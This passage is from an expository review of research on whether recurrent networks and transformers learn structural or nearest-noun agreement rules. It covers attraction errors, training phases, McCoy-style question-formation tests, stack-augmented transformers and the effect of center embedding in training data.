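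Sorting sentences by difficulty avoids the problem with averages. The previous section covered the easiest and hardest sentences in Li and colleagues' French experiment, those where all four of their shortcuts work and those where none does. All four work on 47% of the sentences. The table shows percent accuracy for each group before and after shuffling the words that come before the participle.

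| Shortcuts that work | Sentences | LSTM | LSTM, shuffled | Transformer | Transformer, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0 | 73.6 | 95.1 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5 | 52.0 | 89.5 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7 | 35.3 | 84.2 | 37.4 |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 74.1 | 32.6 |

The two architectures score nearly the same when the words are shuffled, so transformers are no better at guessing from an unordered set of words. Where no shortcut works, correct word order raises the transformers' accuracy by 41.5 points and the LSTMs' by fewer than 5. The LSTMs' 34.9% accuracy is well below chance, so they usually chose the wrong form that the shortcuts predict.

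Transformers still lost accuracy steadily as fewer shortcuts worked. If they applied only the structural rule, the number of working shortcuts shouldn't matter. Some of the decline may have other causes, such as longer or more unusual sentences in the harder groups, or a bias toward the singular if those groups contain more plurals. The LSTMs were right on 96.4% of singular participles but only 51.6% of plural ones.

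In *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (2023), the same team, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, compared this construction with ordinary subject-verb agreement. They collected 27,582 French sentences with a relative clause between the subject and its verb. They also added a fifth shortcut to their earlier list, agreement with the noun before the closest "que" ("that").

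All five fail on a sentence about men the speaker has stationed tonight along a road the king has to take. Its main verb, "prendront" ("will take"), is plural because of "hommes" ("men"). The first noun is "soir" ("evening"), the last is "roi" ("king"), and the one before the closest "que" is "route" ("road"). All three are singular.

Transformers got 98.9% of the verbs and 94.6% of the participles right, while LSTMs got 94.3% and 82.1%. Both did better on the verbs, even though the verbs were on average 11 words from the noun they agree with and the participles only 5. This is probably because nearly every training sentence has subject-verb agreement, while only 0.35% have this kind of participle agreement.

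For both kinds of agreement, accuracy again fell as fewer shortcuts worked. On the hardest sentences, transformers still chose the right form most of the time, while LSTMs fell below chance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the LSTMs had fewer parameters and only 2 layers, compared with the transformers' 16.

### Nested clauses

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, found sentences where transformers don't have a better rule, although the French results might suggest that they do. The researchers compared "The keys that the man holds are" with "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". Each has an inner verb, "holds", and an outer verb, "are".

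On the shorter sentences, four sizes of GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb and had error rates of at most 20% on the outer one. This is good evidence against the nearest-noun rule for the outer verb, because the noun nearest to it is "man". But a model could still get both verbs right by combining two shortcuts, matching the outer verb to the first noun and the inner verb to the nearest noun.

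This combination fails on the longer sentences, because the subject of the inner verb is neither the first noun nor the nearest. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", GPT-2 models of every size did worse than chance on the inner verb, "holds", but better than chance on the outer verb, even though it is further from its subject.

The first-noun, nearest-noun and majority rules all predict this failure. They also predict failure on the mirror image, "The key that the men near the cabinet", where the inner verb should be plural and the other two nouns are singular. But the GPT-2 models fell below chance only when the inner subject was singular. Two plural attractors combined with a general bias toward plural verbs would produce this pattern, since the bias lowers accuracy on singular subjects and raises it on plural ones. Lakretz and colleagues found more errors on singular subjects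 in almost every model. RoBERTa, a transformer that sees the words on both sides of the verb, fell below chance on both versions.

More capable models do better here. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the large model outperformed people on almost all nested structures. Both it and a smaller model improved significantly when the prompt contained eight examples. However, a prompt with examples tests something different from a bare sentence, because examples that use the same construction as the test may show the model which noun the verb should agree with.

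### What an attraction error proves

People also say "The key to the cabinets are missing". *When linearity prevails over hierarchy in syntax* (Willer Gold, Arsenijević and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which speakers made errors like this about 13% of the time. The usual view is that English speakers know the structural rule and sometimes misapply it, not that they follow the nearest-noun rule, and the same could be true of a model.

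Some apparent errors are correct under a different reading of the sentence. One of the Italian nonsense items that Gulordava and colleagues used means "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", and the test counts "pedestrian" as right only if it agrees with "orchard". Both the speakers and the LSTM preferred the form that agrees with "rules", which is also grammatical and means "orchard of truly pedestrian rules".

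In some languages, agreement with the nearest noun is part of the grammar. Willer Gold and colleagues tested speakers of South Slavic languages at six sites, with 30 people at each. Participants completed sentences such as "Requests and decisions were authenticated", where "requests" is feminine, "decisions" is neuter and the participle has to take a gender. At every site, participants made the participle agree with the second noun, which was closer to the verb, at least three times as often as with the first. Many used the default masculine instead. In a separate experiment, participants rated agreement with the closer noun as more acceptable than agreement with the first.

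This preference was limited to nouns joined by "and". When the second noun was inside a relative clause, speakers tested with the same method mostly chose agreement with the head. Willer Gold and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that neither of two joined nouns is the head of the whole phrase, so there is no head for the structural rule to apply to. A model of Serbian or Slovenian that chose agreement with the closer of two joined nouns would be imitating speakers of that language, and this choice would not show how it handles phrases like "the key to the cabinets".

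An error on an ordinary attractor sentence has two possible explanations. The model may follow a linear rule, at least some of the time, or it may look for the subject but confuse it with a similar noun. Error rates alone can't distinguish between them. A model that used the nearest-noun rule on one sentence in ten and the structural rule on the others would make errors on about 10% of mismatched sentences, and so might a model that looked for the subject but picked the wrong noun one time in ten.

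Psychologists have developed the second reading in detail. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) describes a theory in which readers who reach a verb search their memory for a noun with the right features. At "are" in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", they look for a plural subject. "Key" is the subject but "cabinets" is plural, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and overlook the error.

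The theory also predicts errors unrelated to number. People judge "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "The drawer with the handle cut the bread", because knives cut. The extra noun is in the same position in both sentences, so a rule about word order can't explain the difference. Timkey and Linzen built a language model with a single attention head and found that its attention reproduced both kinds of interference.

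The theory doesn't apply directly to the tests in this section, because when a model chooses between "is" and "are", the verb isn't in its input yet. The model therefore can't use the verb's number to search for a plural noun, and any interference has to come from other ways the attractor resembles a subject.

### Moving the attractor

If errors come from a preference for likely word pairs, such as "journalists climb", they should disappear when other words separate the attractor from the verb. Zacharopoulos and colleagues tested this idea in the experiment described in the previous section, and GPT-Neo was near chance only when the attractor was next to the verb.

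They also tested 34 people and T5, a transformer that another group had trained to correct grammar. Participants saw the words one at a time and pressed a button to judge the sentence. They made more errors when the attractor and subject differed in number, but this effect was significant only when the attractor was next to the verb. The mismatch affected their response times at both distances. T5 performed at chance when a mismatched attractor was next to the verb, while people mostly answered correctly.

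Distance doesn't decide between the two readings because, as Zacharopoulos and colleagues note, memory interference could produce the same result if the memory of the attractor fades with distance. They point to a better test, in which the attractor doesn't come between the subject and the verb. In "The players that the teacher encourages", the subject of "encourages" is "teacher", which is also the nearest noun. Neither the nearest-noun rule nor a preference for common word pairs would let the attractor, "players", influence the verb.

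*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) reports this test on eleven transformers with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The test measures surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, so each extra bit halves the probability.

They began with ordinary attractors. In "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", the plural "posters" lowered the surprisal of the incorrect "were" by 2.4 bits on average, making it about five times as likely. All eleven models showed this effect, and people likewise read the incorrect verb faster after a plural attractor. But the models still strongly preferred the correct verb, whereas a nearest-noun rule would have favored "were". Their averages imply that the plural attractor reduced the odds of "was" over "were" from roughly 150 to 1 to roughly 30 to 1.

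In sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote", the attractor "marines" comes before the subject "officer". All the models except the three from the XGLM family still gave the incorrect "want" a higher probability with "marines" than with "marine". People show the same effect. The effect is hard to reconcile with a nearest-noun rule, even one that a model uses only occasionally, and fits interference much better.

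The rest of the results fit neither interpretation. When the subject was plural, ten of the eleven models gave the correct "want" a higher probability after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". Interference from the first noun should have made the plural verb less likely after the singular "marine". Von der Malsburg and Padó describe the results for relative clauses as "chaotic", with large differences between model families.

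Sentences with two attractors further support the linear reading. In people, as the previous section noted, the noun closer to the subject causes more errors than the one closer to the verb. In *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, Wilson, Zhou and Frank had 32 versions of T5 change past-tense sentences into the present. Every version made more errors when the mismatched noun was next to the verb, and the difference was significant in all but two. Two mismatched nouns caused more errors than one, which isn't the case for people.

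Their sentences were somewhat ambiguous about which noun the last phrase modifies, but Wilson and colleagues found the same tendency in a preliminary test on sentences from an experiment with people. Together, these experiments rule out a pure nearest-noun rule for most of the transformers tested, but they don't show whether the influence of word order is a separate shortcut or part of how the model searches for the subject.

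### Phases during training

The verb a model chooses can also change during training. Michaelov and Arnett followed models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, using ten random starting points for each size. In the first two phases, described in the previous section, the models prefer the more frequent verb form and then start to match the verb to the noun just before it. For "is" and "are", the second phase begins between about steps 128 and 512. In a third phase, accuracy improves on all combinations of singular and plural nouns, including those with mismatched attractors.

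The average over all combinations hides the first two phases. It shows little improvement until steps 256 to 512, and then a rise.

The second phase generally came later for verbs that the models split into two tokens, such as "admires", which gave a clue to the cause. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn how common single words are, then pairs of words, then sequences of three. Matching "is" to the preceding noun takes only a pair. But when a model predicts the second token of a singular verb, the noun is two tokens back, so the model needs a sequence of three. The researchers leave open whether the models count sequences or learn to use longer and longer contexts.

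On this account, a model in the second phase behaves much as if it followed the nearest-noun rule, then moves away from that rule later. Attraction errors in a small or briefly trained model may therefore be weak evidence of what the architecture can learn. More training data doesn't always reduce these errors. When Wilson and colleagues compared T5 models trained on simple English, such as speech to children, those trained on more data made more errors on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun just before the verb. Models trained on standard English showed no such increase.

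All the attractors in Michaelov and Arnett's sentences were in prepositional phrases after the subject. The third phase therefore fits the first-noun rule and the structural rule equally well.

### Results from 2026

Larger models make fewer agreement errors, but not necessarily because attractors influence them less. In von der Malsburg and Padó's experiment with prepositional phrases, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the surprisal of incorrect verbs by about 1.4 bits. They found no other effect of size, so the attractor's influence did not detectably shrink. In terms of the previous section's simple model of log probabilities, the subject's influence grew while the attractor's stayed about the same.

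*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* tested 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text. It taught each model an invented noun and its plural from 30 examples, changing only the entries for the two new words. In one condition, the captions for the singular and plural were identical apart from the new word, so only the number of creatures in the picture distinguished singular from plural.

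Both models then chose the right verb more often than chance, with zero to three attractors between the new noun and the verb. The nearest-noun rule would have failed on every sentence with an attractor. Accuracy was lower than for real nouns and fell as the number of attractors grew. That decline is also evidence against a strict first-noun rule, which attractors after the subject would not affect.

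*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the range of models to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It uses 1,200 prompts with attractors of the opposite number to look for an internal component that six models share. Some prompts have ungrammatical word order, such as "There key near the boxes", to force the models to rely on the head noun instead of its position. But "key" is still the first noun, so a model could choose the right verb by following the first-noun rule.

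Half of the prompts begin with "In the past,", and this phrase does more to separate the rules. In "In the past, the keys to the cabinet", the first noun is "past" and the nearest is "cabinet", both singular, but the correct verb is plural. A model that gets such prompts right isn't following the first-noun, nearest-noun or majority rule, though it could still be skipping every noun that follows a preposition.

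## Models trained on sentences that fit both rules

A pretrained model that picks the right verb may do so because it has seen many sentences on which the nearest-noun rule fails. To find out which rule a network learns without such evidence, researchers train a small network from scratch only on sentences that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers. The training examples alone can't explain why the network follows one rule on the test, so the explanation has to involve the network's design or the way it learns. Researchers call the network's tendency to favor one rule an inductive bias.

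### Question formation and tense reinflection

Most of this research uses two tasks from McCoy and colleagues, who generated the sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. In question formation, the network receives a statement and a marker, either "copy" or "question", and outputs the statement unchanged or as a question. In tense reinflection, it receives a past-tense sentence and either copies it or changes it to the present. "Swam" is the same for one zebra or several, so the choice between "swims" and "swim" depends on the other words in the sentence.

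The question example below comes from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), and the tense example comes from McCoy and colleagues.

| | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|
| Input | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | My zebra by the yaks swam. |
| Structural rule | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | My zebra by the yaks swims. |
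| Linear rule | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | My zebra by the yaks swim. |

For each task, half of the 100,000 training examples only require copying. In the training questions, the subject never has a relative clause, so the main auxiliary is always the first one. Statements like the one about the walrus appear only as copying examples. In the tense task, each training sentence to be changed to the present has nouns that are all singular or all plural, so agreeing with the nearest noun always produces the right verb form.

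Networks often garble the rest of a question, so McCoy and colleagues score only its first word. They leave out sentences whose two auxiliaries are the same word. They also leave out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because the subject's number would reveal the answer. Most networks start the question with one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a score near 0% means the network follows the linear rule. For tense reinflection, the score is the share of sentences with the right main verb.

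Neither test excludes every word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the subject is always the first noun in the tense task, so the first-noun rule gets a perfect score. In the question task, a rule also gets a perfect score if it moves the first auxiliary, or the second one when "who" or "that" comes before the first.

### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

McCoy and colleagues first tested recurrent networks. They combined three types (simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs) with three attention settings and trained 100 copies of each combination. Only two combinations mostly followed the structural rule on questions. GRUs had a median score of 78% with location-based attention, which ignores the content of the input positions, but only 17% with content-based attention. Simple recurrent networks did better with content-based attention (64%) than with location-based attention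 (43%). The LSTMs' medians were all 5% or lower.

On tense reinflection, no recurrent network that learned the task had a median above 4%. A general bias toward structural rules should show up on both tasks, so McCoy and colleagues conclude that the two successful combinations don't have one.

One likely reason for the gap between GRUs and LSTMs is that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Having no limit makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so to learn rules about position. Limiting the LSTM's memory in the same way raised its question score from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

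Only a network structured like the sentence's syntax tree clearly succeeded, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It combines word vectors into phrase vectors, and phrase vectors into one sentence vector, then reverses the process to produce the output.

This network scored only 5% and 7% when its trees branched the same way for every sentence. An ordinary GRU that received the correct trees as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. These two controls show that the correct tree had to determine the order of the computation. This is a lot of help, since the network received the trees of both the input and output sentences.

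Even so, the tree didn't force the network to follow the structural rule. When McCoy and colleagues trained it on examples that fit only the linear rule, it learned that rule almost perfectly.

### Transformers and the late switch

Transformers at first looked worse than recurrent networks. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained three-layer transformers on both tasks with ten random starting points. The median score on questions was 0.03%, the lowest of all the architectures they tested. The transformers also followed the linear rule on tense.

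Two further tasks gave the same result. In one, the models had to negate sentences like "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". The transformers put "not" after the first auxiliary instead of in the main clause, where it belongs. In the other, the models had to identify whom "himself" refers to in "The boy by the king sees himself". The transformers mostly chose the king, the noun nearest to the verb, whereas LSTMs without attention chose the boy in a median of 65.8% of cases. Petty and Frank concluded that large transformers succeed on syntax tests mainly because of their massive training data.

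Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, got a different result by training their models for much longer. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out sentences of the familiar kinds stops improving. At that point, these models averaged below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense. After 300,000 training steps, the averages had risen to nearly 90% on questions and nearly 80% on tense.

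Murty and colleagues call this late switch structural grokking. "Grokking" is an existing term for cases where a network begins to generalize long after it has learned its training data.

The number of layers also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers, using ten random starting points for each depth, and counted how many eventually passed 80%. Most models of intermediate depth did, but few or none of the shallowest and deepest did. They suggest that earlier studies failed partly because they stopped training too early and partly because their models had too few layers (one to three) or too many (twelve).

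To see what set the successful models apart, they measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate what each model does. Models of the best depth scored highest. Weight size and attention sparsity, which other researchers had linked to grokking, increased in all the models and didn't distinguish good depths from bad ones.

The trees that best approximated each model were close to the correct syntax trees, even for models that failed the test. Recovering a correct tree from a model's internal vectors therefore does not show that the model follows the structural rule.

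### What the network has to predict

Petty and Frank's transformers also differed from those of Murty and colleagues in their training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Ahuja and colleagues were the first to examine this difference systematically. They compared five objectives:

- **Language modeling:** predict every token of the input and the output, each from the tokens before it.
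- **Sequence-to-sequence:** read the input with one half of the network and predict the output with the other.
- **Prefix language modeling:** use a single network, as in language modeling, but count errors only on the output.
- **Classification:** choose one label for the sentence, such as the auxiliary that should start the question.
- **Cloze completion:** fill in blanks where an auxiliary or verb could go.

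In one of their examples, a statement, the question marker and the resulting question come to 21 tokens. The loss for language modeling is

−Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), with *i* from 1 to 21

The sequence-to-sequence loss has the same form but includes only tokens 12 to 21, the question itself.

Ahuja and colleagues tested these objectives on five tasks, leaving out a few combinations that made no sense: question formation in English, question formation in German, tense reinflection, changing active sentences to passive, and "simple agreement", in which the model supplies the verb after a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks". Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on familiar sentence types. On the disambiguating tests, only language modeling did well on all five tasks, averaging about 75% on English question formation and tense reinflection and close to 100% on the others. On the two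 tasks with 75% averages, results varied widely between random starting points, some of which reached 100%.

They then varied the depth, the number of attention heads and the vector size for the other objectives. On English questions, a 12-layer prefix language model did best, averaging 60%. On German questions and the passive, some prefix models matched language modeling. So counting errors on the input helps, but it isn't always necessary.

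The training objective also mattered for recurrent networks, and it explains part of what had looked like an effect of architecture. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, a GRU without attention almost always moved the first auxiliary. When Ahuja and colleagues trained the same kind of network as a language model, it generalized structurally on questions.

Sequence-to-sequence transformers did almost as well as language models on tense, but they may have used a shortcut, since the first-noun rule scores 100% on this task. Their computations showed little tree structure, and a simple classifier recovered word categories such as "singular noun" from their final vectors with only 50% accuracy, compared with 99% for the language models. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that these transformers didn't learn the structural rule.

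For simple agreement, they tested the language models on every verb in the sentence, including those in relative clauses. The first-noun rule gets all the verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and the models did substantially better.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modeling helps because the network has to predict the whole sentence pair, and grouping words into phrases makes that easier. A very short rule is enough to choose the first word of a question, but predicting the statement as well requires a rule for what can follow "my walrus who doesn't sing".

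For questions, the statements may help more directly. McCoy and colleagues note that the statements include sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", in which "do" agrees with the subject, "zebras", rather than the nearest noun, "yak". A model that predicts the statement has to get this agreement right, whereas a model that only copies it can take the verb from its input. This can't explain the results on tense, because McCoy and colleagues removed all such sentences from the tense training set.

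The training objective may also matter well before any late switch. In a 2025 experiment, described below, plain transformers trained as language models averaged 64.5% on questions even though the researchers stopped training early. Petty and Frank also stopped training early, but their transformers scored almost zero.

### The simplicity account

It may seem odd that a network would learn the structural rule when the linear one is so much shorter. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the comparison should be between grammars for whole sentences, not between rules for a single word. They score each grammar *G* on the training data *D* with Bayes' rule:

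p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second, the prior, is larger for simpler grammars. It is the product of the probabilities of all the choices needed to write the grammar down, such as how many phrase types it has, how many rules each type has, and which symbols appear in each rule. With the main setting, each additional phrase type or rule halves one of these probabilities.

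They wrote a context-free grammar, which builds phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject, and a regular grammar, which builds sentences from left to right and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. As extreme cases, they added a "flat" grammar, which lists every sentence type in the data, and a "one-state" grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb.

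The large training set contains the 120 sentence types that the two main grammars share, and the small one contains 12. The table gives the logarithms of the prior, the likelihood and their product. Values closer to zero are better.

| | Structural | Nearest-noun | Flat | One-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, 120 types | −367 | −619 | −4567 | −58 |
| Fit, 120 types | −639 | −616 | −574 | −2297 |
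| Total, 120 types | **−1006** | −1235 | −5141 | −2355 |
| Prior, 12 types | −169 | −190 | −281 | −51 |
| Fit, 12 types | −34 | −30 | −30 | −121 |
| Total, 12 types | −203 | −220 | −311 | **−172** |

On the large set, the nearest-noun grammar fits slightly better than the structural one but has 63 rules instead of 38. A grammar with phrases can describe a relative clause once and reuse that description after both subjects and objects, while a left-to-right grammar has to repeat it. Transformers trained on this set chose the structurally correct main verb nearly 100% of the time.

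On the small set, the one-state grammar wins. Ahuja and colleagues describe this as a regular grammar beating the structural one, which is true because a one-state grammar is a very simple regular grammar. The nearest-noun grammar is a different grammar, and it loses to the structural grammar on both sets. The transformers trained on the small set didn't follow the nearest-noun rule either. Their accuracy was about 50%, whereas following that rule would have given 0%. Changing the number of layers didn't produce a structural preference.

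The account therefore gets both outcomes roughly right, but it gets the second right only because it includes the one-state grammar. Comparing only the two main grammars would have predicted structural generalization on the small set, which didn't happen. The one-state grammar also probably doesn't describe what the network learned, because it has no agreement, even for ordinary sentences.

Ahuja and colleagues got the same ranking on the large set when they changed the prior and when they used an automatic search to simplify the grammars. On the small set, the search produced a context-free grammar that ranked above the one-state grammar, but the context-free grammar no longer enforced the structural rule.

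Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence, from one task and two datasets, is correlational. They don't claim that the transformers contain these grammars, and they don't explain why the models switch to the structural rule so late. They also found a subnetwork that still followed the linear rule inside models that had switched.

### Adding a stack

Tree-structured networks need the correct tree for every sentence. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) instead gave networks a stack to help them build trees. A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first one removed, and many parsing programs use one to keep track of unfinished phrases. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a parser can store the unfinished main clause at "who" and retrieve it after "sing".

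Ordinary training requires smooth changes, so the network can't add or remove an item outright. A "superposition" stack performs each action partially, in proportion to a weight, and blends the results. A "nondeterministic" stack keeps track of all possible sequences of actions at once, so the network can maintain more than one analysis of an unfinished sentence.

DuSell and Cotterell replaced one or two of a transformer's five attention layers with stack layers. All their models had about 200,000 parameters and were trained as language models, without syntax trees. They stopped training once performance on familiar sentence types leveled off, and averaged the results of five runs.

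They scored both the first word and the whole question. A network can start correctly with "Does" but fail to remove "does" from its old position, an error the first-word score would miss. The tense task in this table uses "do" and "does" instead of verb endings. Each figure is the average probability, in percent, of an output that fits the named rule.

| Transformer | First word, structural | Whole question, structural | Whole question, linear | Tense, structural |
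|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 64.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| One superposition layer | 32.5 | 3.9 | 20.2 | 37.0 |
| One nondeterministic layer | 73.2 | 31.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 |
| Two nondeterministic layers | 86.2 | 19.1 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

One nondeterministic layer raised the share of fully correct questions from almost zero to 32%, though individual runs varied widely. Judging a model by the first word of its question can be misleading. The plain transformer usually chose the right auxiliary, but it wrote far more complete questions that fit the linear rule.

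On the tense task, every version still favored the linear rule. With ordinary verb endings, as in McCoy and colleagues' original task, no version scored above about 10%. McCoy and colleagues require success on both tasks, and by that standard a stack doesn't give a transformer a general structural bias.

### What a transformer can represent

McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that GRUs can represent the structural rule even when they learn the linear one. GRUs without attention almost never followed the structural rule after training on ambiguous sentences, but they scored 100% on questions and 91% on tense when the training data included examples that required it.

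In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider grammars in which every sentence has a tree with exactly *d* levels. They prove that a transformer with *d* layers, followed by 5*d* + 7 simpler layers that process each token separately, can make the total probability it gives to words that can't come next as small as one likes. An example of such a word is "are" after "the key to the cabinets".

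The proof constructs the transformer by hand. Each layer handles one level of the tree, with earlier layers combining words into small phrases and later layers combining those into larger ones. The final layers compute which words could continue the sentence. None of them needs more than 4*cBM*² neurons, where *c* is the number of different tree shapes, *B* is the largest number of parts in a phrase and *M* is the largest number of rules at any level. A system that reads from left to right without grouping words into phrases can need a number of internal states that grows exponentially with *d*.

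The attention heads in this construction attend to positions regardless of which words fill them. Each layer has one head for each tree shape, which attends to the fixed positions that make up a phrase in that shape. In effect, the transformer applies a structural rule by looking up positions in a long list of possible trees. For a limited set of tree shapes, a structural rule and a long enough list of position rules give the same answers and differ only in how compact they are.

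The theorem doesn't cover grammars with unlimited nesting, and it doesn't show that training would find these weights. Nandakumar and colleagues cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on artificial grammars with sentences of up to 729 tokens. These transformers almost always generated grammatical sentences, but their training data wasn't ambiguous in the way McCoy and colleagues' data is. Petty and Frank's transformers may have failed because of what they tended to learn, not because of a limit on what transformers can represent.

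### From artificial grammars to natural text

Pretraining on natural text changes the outcome. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on ambiguous tasks of the same kind. DuSell and Cotterell list scores for the multilingual model mT5 of 99% on a version of English question formation and 100% on the German one. Three other pretrained models scored 96%, 87% and 59% on the English version. Pretraining may have given these models a general preference for structural rules, or the pretraining text may have included questions that fit only the structural rule.

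Small models trained from scratch can separate these possibilities, because researchers control all their training data. If such a model passes the disambiguating test, a network can do so without built-in trees or disambiguating examples. A failure is weaker evidence about pretrained models, because their training data isn't ambiguous. Small models' scores also vary so much with depth, training objective and training time that no single score describes transformers in general.

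In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) use natural text but keep some of this control. The poverty of the stimulus is Chomsky's argument that children need an innate bias. Yang and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models, which predict each word from only the four before it, on 10 to 100 million words. In the three smaller training sets, of 10 to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. For one version of these sets, they removed the sentences that directly support the correct rule over its rival.

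Their test has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four kinds of rule. A typical question pair is "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" and "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The other pairs test reflexives ("The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself"), limits on where question words can come from (known as islands), and the contraction "wanna", which is wrong in "Who do you wanna laugh?" The table gives the transformers' accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%. The 100-million-word text is unfiltered, and GPT-2 trained on far more text.

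| Rule | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four rules from 10 million words without direct evidence. The case is weak for questions, where the transformers barely beat guessing and didn't improve with more text. The 5-gram model scored 60.7% on questions at 10 million words, higher than the transformers, even though it can't connect an auxiliary to a verb more than four words away. An above-chance score on these pairs may therefore reflect common word sequences. Much larger models do far better, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test.

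Restoring the direct evidence made little difference to the question scores, which were 55.0%, 53.3% and 54.1% at the three smaller sizes. The sentences providing that evidence made up only about 0.2% of the text. Children improve much faster. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which children formed 38% of such questions correctly between about three and four and a half years of age, and 80% between about four and a half and six. The children had to produce the questions themselves, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the models'.

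Yang and colleagues also tried to build a bias into models trained on 10 million words. They pretrained one model on nested brackets, gave another a temporary preference for recent words, and trained a third so that its attention followed the distances between words in a syntax tree. The model with tree-based attention did best on three general grammar tests. On their own test, the differences were smaller and less consistent, but tree-based attention helped with questions and reflexives.

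## How training data decides between the rules, and how both can coexist in one network

In the question task, only the copying examples include statements with a relative clause inside the subject, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that these sentences largely decide which rule a transformer learns for questions.

Linguists call this arrangement center embedding, because one clause interrupts another. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end.

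### Training with and without center embedding

Qin and colleagues kept all the question examples, which fit both rules, and changed only the statements to be copied. One training set had no such statements, one had only right-branching ones, and one had only center-embedded ones. They trained transformers on each set from 50 random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, here the starting weights and the order of the examples.

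Every network scored perfectly on new questions of the familiar kinds. Most seeds learned the structural rule when the training data included center-embedded statements, but all 50 failed to learn it without them.

The networks that failed had not necessarily learned the linear rule. Trained on only right-branching statements, they scored about 25% on the disambiguating test, the same as choosing randomly among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". These networks had never seen a relative clause after a subject, so the test sentences may have been too unfamiliar. Ahuja and colleagues suspect the same cause for their finding that removing the copying examples lowered scores on questions but not on tense.

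Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the networks still consistently followed the linear rule when 1% of the statements they saw were center-embedded. At the other extreme, making 1% of the statements right-branching clearly reduced the chance of learning the structural rule.

The tense task gives cleaner evidence because its center-embedded sentences can fit both rules. In "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", both nouns are plural, so both rules predict "are". Qin and colleagues varied the share of such sentences in training from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase and near chance on those with a relative clause. At 50%, most seeds succeeded on both. Relative clauses in training therefore helped with prepositional phrases, as in "my zebra by the yaks", even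 though no training sentence contradicted the nearest-noun rule. However, a model using the first-noun rule would also pass this test.

### Why embedding makes a word-order rule costly

In "The bear uses the keys that open the cabinet", each verb agrees with a noun one or two words back, so a model that relies only on the two preceding words can get both verbs right.

In "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", the verb "are" comes right after "bear uses", which gives no hint of a plural. Its subject, "keys", is five words back, and in "The keys that the bear in the cave uses are on the table" it is eight words back. A rule based on word sequences needs a separate entry for each clause that could come between "keys" and "are".

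A left-to-right system could instead store whether "keys" is singular or plural as it processes the clause. But it would need two versions of every internal state in the clause, one for a singular main subject and one for a plural. Each further level of embedding doubles the number of versions. A rule based on phrases avoids this duplication, and Qin and colleagues argue that a tree tracks subjects and verbs more efficiently in such sentences.

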